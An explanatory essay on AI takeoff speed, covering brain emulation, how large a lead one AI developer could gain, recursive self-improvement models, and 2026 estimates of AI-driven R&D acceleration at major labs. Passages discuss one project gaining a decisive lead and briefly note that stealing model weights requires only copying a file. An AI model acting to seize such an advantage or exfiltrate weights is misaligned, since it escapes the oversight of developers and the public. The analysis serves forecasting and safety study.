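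Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest map so far, published in September 2026, which covers the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and contains more than 166,000 neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers soon had the map playing Doom. In other videos, the fly seemed to be playing the rhythm game Beat Saber.

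Mineault (2026) replies in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strengths or delays. The creator of the Beat Saber video admitted that the system had learned one song and made little use of what the fly saw.

Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a model works as the brain does. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs.

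In March 2026, another company, Eon Systems, demonstrated a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself. It can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). An emulated engineer with the same defect would be useless for Shulman's plan, because research consists largely of learning things.

Computing speed no longer looks likely to be the last requirement for brain simulation to be met. Schons estimates that a very simple simulation of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors, and the largest AI companies already have many times that number. Researchers still lack data about living brains and an understanding of how connections between neurons change. In Sandberg's model, this situation allows sudden breakthroughs and large overhangs.

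But trained AI systems will probably be doing most research long before anyone emulates a person. Shulman's argument also applies to them, since their owners can make as many copies of a capable AI researcher as their computers can run.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

A brain scan would digitise all of a person's skills at once, whereas software has mostly acquired human skills separately. Electronic calculators replaced rooms full of clerks, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's programs later mastered Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. Different organisations were first to digitise different skills, and being first with one rarely helped with the next. On this reading, digitisation does happen one system at a time, but this spreads the change over many systems and years.

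Hanson's 1994 essay also allows that computers might outperform people at many specific tasks without being able to replace them. As long as people remained necessary, most of the world's wealth would still lie in their ability to work.

Recent progress has been uneven. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty within six months. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs.

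Even so, the effects can be sudden at the end. Suppose a job consists of 20 equal tasks, and software takes over one each year at no cost. The worker can handle twice as much after ten years, ten times as much after 18, and twenty times as much after 19. After 20, the job no longer needs a worker. Twenty companies may have automated one task each, but whoever automates the last one can buy the other 19 and offer the complete service.

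One training run gives a language model many skills at once, much as a brain scan would, but several companies carry out such runs within months of one another, so language models don't fit either reading neatly.

### What a lead is worth

How much those months matter depends on how fast the systems improve. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, with the follower a time *L* behind, and the ability of each doubles every *D*. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

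2^(L/D).

| Lead | Ability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

With yearly doublings, a six-month lead resembles the gap between two good competitors, but with monthly doublings it could make the follower irrelevant.

The leader also needs hardware, because each copy of a system needs computers to run on. Suppose the leader owns a fifth of the world's suitable chips, everyone else is equally far behind, and ability is measured as work done per chip. To match the combined output of all the others, the leader's systems must have four times the ability of theirs. That requires a lead of two doubling times, which is two years if ability doubles every year and two months if it doubles every month.

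The formula reveals a weak point in Hanson's account of emulation. He expected the leader to be up to about a year ahead and the new economy to double every month or faster. A one-year lead would then put the leader ahead by a factor of at least 4,096. Hanson avoids this result because, in his account, the first emulations are expensive and the boom starts only after rivals have caught up. With a large overhang, emulations might be cheap from the first week, and a year's lead could be decisive.

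Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a similar caution about AI that builds better AI. If doubling times shrink while a rival stays a few months behind, the leader's advantage grows and a winner-take-all outcome becomes more likely. But the lag may shrink as well, since the rival also has AI researchers and can learn from what the leader has done.

### Leaks, imitation and purchase

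Shulman pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and that armies keep them much longer when the people involved support the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union through scientists who sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from Germany more successfully. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets were impossible to keep. Human projects leak much more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, and he thought that was enough to prevent a comparable lead.

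Even a very good leak doesn't remove a lead at once. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, because it had to build reactors and factories as well as learn the design. Similarly, an AI laboratory that obtains a rival's method still has to find the chips and do its own training run. If ability doubles monthly, a leader six months ahead has a 64-fold advantage. A leak that cuts the lead to two months reduces that advantage to fourfold.

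Stealing the finished model would remove the gap almost entirely, provided the thief has enough chips to run it. A model is easier to steal than a bomb, because the thief needs to copy only a file.

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called *distillation*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that distillation could make small existing models much better at mathematics and programming. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large model R1. The same month, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that a rival, which it suspected was DeepSeek, had distilled OpenAI's models.

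Customers can also rent a leading model, which gives them much of its ability without the means to improve it. In Hanson's emulation story, the leader sells for the enormous revenue, even though selling risks more leaks. Shulman doubted that a leader who understood the stakes would sell so early, and he was sure that no major government would allow the sale. He expected the government to seize the technology and use it for its own project.

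Miller objects that a follower may not need to match the leader's earnings. If investors expect a company to make a profit eventually, they will lend it whatever it needs, so higher earnings give the leader no financial advantage. This has largely been true of AI so far, as investors have funded several competing laboratories at once. But a well-funded follower still can't recover lost time, and it can buy chips only if manufacturers and governments are willing to supply them.

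### How far ahead the leaders are

According to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index of ability by October 2026, so no single laboratory had a lead. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied slightly lower.

The lag of *open-weight* models, which anybody can download, gives a rough upper limit on how far behind a well-equipped newcomer has to start. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts this lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for the best closed models, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could complete tasks about 74 per cent longer (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74). Epoch AI also found an average gap of about four months on its own index.

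In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matched what closed models could do six or seven months earlier. At the doubling time Mozilla measured, a seven-month lag would correspond to a factor of 2.4. That would not let a laboratory with a fifth of the chips match everyone else, though a cyberattack may need only one ability that the defenders lack.

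Whether the gap between open-weight and closed models appears to be closing depends heavily on the test. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Averaged over 18 tests, however, the lag was just under five months and had hardly changed. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed leaders, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

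Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that every test suits the models of a particular period. Once the best models have nearly mastered a test, they can't score much higher even if they improve, so weaker models seem to catch up. The gap can reappear on a new test.

All these figures compare released models, but the leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased ones. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If the leader holds a model back for three months and the follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of 4.4 months is really 7.4 months, and the factor rises from 1.74 to about 2.5. If both companies wait equally long, the measured lag is correct.

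Outsiders also can't distil a private model, because they can't query it. A laboratory that used its best model only for its own research would lose revenue but keep its lead for longer. Such a laboratory is the closest current equivalent to Shulman's project with its secretly copied engineers.

### When one project could pull away

For trained AI systems, the third step of the argument has failed so far. Owners copy their models freely, but rivals have similar models within months, so the lead amounts to about a factor of two. The step could still succeed if a laboratory found a method that rivals could not infer from its products, kept it private, and used it to shorten its own doubling time while theirs stayed the same. The laboratory would also need access to enough hardware, which would be easier for a state that controlled most of a country's chips than for a company.

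The argument for a sudden jump looks stronger for emulation in one respect, because cheap computing is already accumulating and a working model of the brain might turn it into a large workforce very quickly. It looks weaker in another, because someone would first have to scan brains on an industrial scale and show that the model worked in smaller animals. If a mouse emulation learns normally and several groups can reproduce it within a year, Hanson's picture of a close race will look realistic. Shulman's picture of one group with a long lead will look realistic if only one group can make the emulation work for five years.

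For AI, the most informative figure would be the lag divided by the doubling time, with private models included. Laboratories could tell an independent body when each internal model first reached a given level. The body could then record how long a second developer took to reach it and how long it took for an equivalent to become available to download. If doubling times fell from five and a half months to one, the leader's advantage would stay near 1.74 if the lag shrank in proportion, but would rise to 21 if the lag stayed at 4.4 months.

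## Can self-improvement feed on itself?

Doubling times are most likely to fall if AI systems take over AI research. Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow, but if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could slow even with very clever machines doing the research. Economists and AI researchers have therefore tried to calculate how quickly the work would have to get harder for self-improvement to die out.

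### Three kinds of growth

The simplest model of self-improvement is

dA/dt = kA^p

A is a measure of AI ability, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains, so it combines effort and difficulty, which are separate in Bostrom's formula. If p is 1, a system with twice the ability gains twice as many points a year, so its percentage growth is unchanged. If p is below 1, percentage growth slows as ability rises, and if p is above 1, it speeds up.

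Take a system that starts at A = 1, with k = 1 per year. When p isn't 1, the solution is

A^(1−p) = 1 + (1 − p)t,

where t is the time in years. To find how long a thousandfold gain takes at p = 0.8, put in A = 1,000. The left side is 1,000^0.2, or 3.98, so t is 2.98 ÷ 0.2, or 14.9 years.

| p | Time from 1 to 1,000 | Time from 1,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.9 years | 59 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
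| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 11 months |

At p = 1.2 the solution becomes A^−0.2 = 1 − 0.2t. The right side reaches zero at year 5, where A would have to be infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects ability to become infinite, since something would stop the growth first. But the equation could still describe a very large rise well until growth stopped.

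The speed of a takeoff depends on k as well as the exponent, so a process that is slowing down can be much faster than one heading for a singularity. If k is 0.1 instead of 1, everything takes ten times as long, and the thousandfold gain at p = 1.2 takes 37 years. If k is 10, the same gain takes only 18 months at p = 0.8, even though progress slows throughout.

### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research improves technology:

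dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the technology is twice as good, the same researchers improve it at only 71 per cent of the previous percentage rate.

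With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1. Jones argued that technology keeps growing exponentially because the number of researchers keeps growing too.

AI could supply those researchers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI systems do all the research. The number of them that can run at once is the available computing power C multiplied by A, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

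dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the basic equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. For example, p is 1.2 when λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and 0.8 when the two values are swapped.

This calculation concerns only the number of artificial researchers, not how intelligent each one is. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

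### Estimating the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, instead uses the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation with steady growth, r = λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1.

The two numbers aren't interchangeable, though. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 and the curve in the earlier example becomes vertical at year 5. With λ = 0.35 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.4, but p is only 1.1 and the curve becomes vertical at year 10. (Ord writes r for the exponent p, so his r is a different quantity from Eth and Davidson's.)

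Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that needs 18, it takes four and a half. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the number needed rises by only half each time, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the efficiency curve becomes vertical after eight months.

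We can estimate r for real software by comparing how fast efficiency has risen with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely largely on work by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort. They also made a rougher estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm for large problems became about 28 per cent more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent.

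| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning video games from limited data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields, but its plausible range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold. They argue that its central estimate is too low for AI software as a whole because it leaves out new abilities and the improvements that developers make after training. Accounting for either might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing throughout the period they studied and wouldn't grow in their scenario.

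These adjustments are larger than the gap between the original estimate and the threshold, so the data don't establish which side of it AI research falls on. Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree wildly about how much AI progress would accelerate.

The value of r also matters less in the first year than one might expect. Suppose that when AI takes over the research, software efficiency doubles in the first month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and without any physical limit efficiency would become infinite on day 81.

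### Why the length of each round matters

The basic equation treats improvement as continuous, but laboratories improve AI in rounds, designing, training and testing each model before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and shows that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

Even in a continuous model, growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity, where it becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A. Starting from 10, with natural logarithms and time in years, A reaches 100 after about eight months, 10,000 after another eight and 100 million after eight more. The number of zeros keeps doubling, but A stays finite. Ord thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total rose. The case is narrow, though, because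 replacing log A with any positive power of A, however small, produces a singularity.

Improvement in rounds of fixed length normally produces this kind of growth. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, continuous growth takes A to infinity in one year. If the system instead adds A² at the end of each year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five years. This is extremely fast, but A stays finite because there are only finitely many rounds in any period and each adds a finite amount.

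Ord proves that a singularity requires A to grow without limit and the total length of all the rounds to be finite. Generation time must therefore approach zero fast enough to keep that total finite. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, more than 12,000 of them fit into ten years, but the total time still grows without limit. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total is finite, and even a gain of one point per round produces a singularity.

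The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. If computing speeds double every two years and computers take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. In practice, a chip factory can't keep halving the time it needs to produce a new chip.

A system that doubles its ability every round, starting with a 12-month round, illustrates the effect of a minimum generation time.

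| Generation time | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 10 years | 10 years |
| Half as long each round | Just under 24 months | About 17 hours |
| Half as long each round, but never under 1 month | 28.5 months | 10 months |

The minimum adds less than five months to the first ten doublings. It slows the next ten enormously, but they still raise ability a thousandfold in ten months. Ruling out a singularity therefore does very little to rule out a fast takeoff.

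Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over from people, settle into a much faster exponential when generation time reaches its minimum, and then level off as ability nears some ceiling. That ceiling might be the most that present kinds of chip, training data or neural network allow, rather than the limit of intelligence itself.

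Outsiders would have trouble telling whether progress was heading for a singularity. If the monthly growth rate of ability kept rising by ten percentage points, from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and so on, ability would never become infinite in a finite time. But after the first three months, many people would probably conclude that a singularity was coming.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even reach infinity through an ordinary improvement. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between those mistakes becomes infinite, although it may be no better at anything else.

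### How strong the loop is now

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for AI that does only part of it. They call acceleration self-sustaining if percentage growth rises as AI improves, even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

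- the returns to research, r
- how much effective research effort rises when AI ability rises
- how much AI ability rises when software efficiency rises

If AI did all the research and doubling efficiency always doubled research effort, the last two factors would multiply to 1. The condition would then be the same as Eth and Davidson's, that r must exceed 1. If AI does only part of the work, the product of those two factors can be below 1, in which case r must be higher.

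The researchers take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on Epoch AI's general index, which rises by about 6.5 points when computing power rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), and they assume that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect. The condition then requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if the newer model made the company's research more than about 15 per cent more productive than the older one did.

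They estimate the actual figure from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6. Like Fermi's reactor when k was below 1, a loop of that strength can't sustain itself, but it amplifies outside inputs. With steady growth in researchers and computing, progress would be more than twice as fast as without the loop.

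Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They also point out that engineers' productivity differs from research productivity, because laboratories also spend heavily on computing. In one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. By the usual economic reasoning, making those researchers four times as productive would raise total research effort only 1.6-fold. The gain would then be about 3 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly five times stronger to sustain itself.

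The technology writer Ramez Naam is similarly sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

These calculations describe an average over the recent past. AI presumably helps more with each generation, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, so its strength could later pass 1. Even then the acceleration might be temporary, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only from 100 to 50.5, and improving that process further can save at most another 0.5.

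They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI might get better at improving its own code, and perhaps at mathematics, at an accelerating rate without a similar acceleration in messier kinds of work. But revenue from better AI can pay for more chips and data, which strengthens the loop if computing power isn't fixed.

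### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, which need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. If a project needs six weeks of thinking and four weeks of experiments, AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten weeks to just over four. Even faster thinking can't bring it below four weeks.

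Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If those four weeks of experiments needed a tenth of the computing, the whole project would take about three days. Artificial researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and learn from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that needed less than a thousandth as much computing.

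The reply works only if small experiments are informative enough. If every experiment has to use as much computing power as the largest training run, and that run uses a tenth of a laboratory's computers, the laboratory can do only ten experiments at a time, however good its algorithms are. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose benefits grow with scale, which makes the objection stronger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms are no use until there is more computing power to run them. But they add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because computing power was growing, and would have a reason to look for other methods if it stopped growing.

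Nobody has settled how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. An attempt to estimate this from past price changes was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

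### Training takes months

A better training method doesn't help until someone has completed a training run with it. Eth and Davidson answer that developers choose how long to train, and would choose shorter runs if their models went out of date within weeks. If software became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing. If they could repeat this every round, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and all later runs combined would take less than four days.

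Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This still holds under Ord's argument if they mean very fast growth, such as the ten doublings in 28.5 months. It is too optimistic if they mean growth that becomes vertical, which would require a new 30-fold gain for every round and no minimum length for a training run.

Testing also takes time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may come to require more resources. It adds that an AI can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, which is roughly what happened to EURISKO.

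### Ideas get harder to find

Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that AI may have to keep getting better just to prevent a slowdown. The estimate that inputs and efficiency have both tripled each year supports him. But the equations already include the rising difficulty, as β, so the outcome still depends on whether the artificial workforce grows fast enough to overcome it.

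In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI self-improvement will feed on itself. He starts from AI's recent success in mathematics, where it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI proves theorems but doesn't find profound new questions. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where laboratories mainly want to know what works. He thinks trying huge numbers of modest ideas would be far more valuable there than in mathematics. He reports that an AI researcher argues people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

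One critic objected that somebody has to define a good measure of progress before an AI can improve by that measure, and that defining it is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Games are a sensible choice, but the history of ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the settings around the model.

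The critic also doubted that AI could supply the necessary data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main phase of training than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine learning researchers do this work themselves, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* adds that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less data and computing.

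These replies make it more plausible that AI can do the research, but they don't show that r is above 1. Patel expects automation to fit as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into one year, which could happen even if later years brought less. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts instead that friction in the loop will make progress look closer to linear than exponential. In the basic equation, that would require p to be near zero, well below what most of the estimates of r suggest for fully automated research with no other bottleneck.

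### Fast, but not necessarily in jumps

Most of these results concern the speed of takeoff. A large artificial workforce makes a fast takeoff more likely even if r is somewhat below 1, and so does a shorter generation time, even if that time can't fall below some minimum. Takeoff could also be fast without accelerating growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast from one year to the next, each year would bring as much progress as humans used to make in a decade. The self-improvement loop is weak at present, which makes a fast takeoff driven by software alone less likely in the near future, though this could change within a few generations of AI.

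The basic equation doesn't produce discontinuities at any value of p. At p = 1.2, A^−0.2 falls in a straight line from 1 to zero over five years, so anyone plotting it could see the steep part coming. A jump is more likely if the gains per round become large while each round still takes a long time. In the example where the system adds A² once a year, it goes from 1,806 points to 3.3 million in a single step, with no version in between to test. Slow training would then make the takeoff less continuous, though it would also keep the rise from becoming vertical.

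Whether growth is singular or just faster than any exponential does not determine whether it will be fast or discontinuous. Both kinds of growth can be slow for decades if k is small, and something will stop both before they reach infinity. Generation time is more useful for judging how much warning there will be, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report theirs. The next model could be a much larger jump than the last if the gain per round grew while rounds still took several months. If rounds shrank to weeks and gains were modest, there would be plenty of intermediate models but very little time to study them.

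## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times, which would give outsiders one useful number from inside each company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, saw much more than that in 2026, when it had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

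In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

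The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index of ability. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the wider comparison less reliable.

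METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the *AI 2027* forecasters, gives the same figure. If the pace were only 1.4 times the old one, the same share would mean that AI alone had raised it to about 1.3 times.

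METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check how METR reached 80 per cent from there, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is believable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

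Anthropic had also been cautious in public, reporting in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the private version of the report that the speedup was plausibly already above twofold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

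Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. With the unreleased models included, the scores look much more like a steeper trend. This is an example, with actual data, of the problem of private intermediate versions discussed earlier.

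### What the laboratories measure themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic got this figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

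An AI rating its own maker's use of AI may well rate it too high. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, because such a bias would probably have raised the ratings for both months. But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74 per cent at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude.

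OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

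Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failure from scratch. At March's success rate, the average time per task falls from 3 hours to 2.8. At October's it falls to 2.1, which makes the work 1.4 times as fast. By the same calculation, the task of checking training runs now takes 1.1 hours on average, but inference coding still takes 2.75. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the agents' progress.

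OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates such results from inputs, such as how heavily researchers use the agents. Those inputs have grown very quickly. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of users went from around $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that researchers find the agents worth running, or at least that they are allowed to keep running them, but research output need not have grown in proportion to spending.

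Google DeepMind's results look quite different. According to Decrypt, it reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, the pace might have fallen to 70 per cent of the old rate without AI. If AI brought it back to 100 per cent, AI would be responsible for nearly a third of current progress and there would still be no acceleration. (Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.)

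### From eight times the code to 1.4 times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, works out what this implies for research as a whole.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which is standard in economics, raises each input to the power of its share of the work. Eight to the power of 0.5 is about 2.8, so the researchers' total output rises 2.8-fold. But research also needs computing power for experiments. To account for this, Kwa borrows an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a power of 0.55, which reduces the gain to about 1.8-fold (2.8 to the power of 0.55).

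Better software is only part of AI progress, since companies also train on more computing power. If software used to account for half of the progress and now improves 1.8 times as fast, overall progress is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.4 times as fast.

| What someone might measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 |
| A researcher's total output | 2.8 |
| Progress in AI software | 1.8 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.4 |

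All four figures could be true of the same company in the same month, so a newspaper that reported the first and a sceptic who cited the last could both be right.

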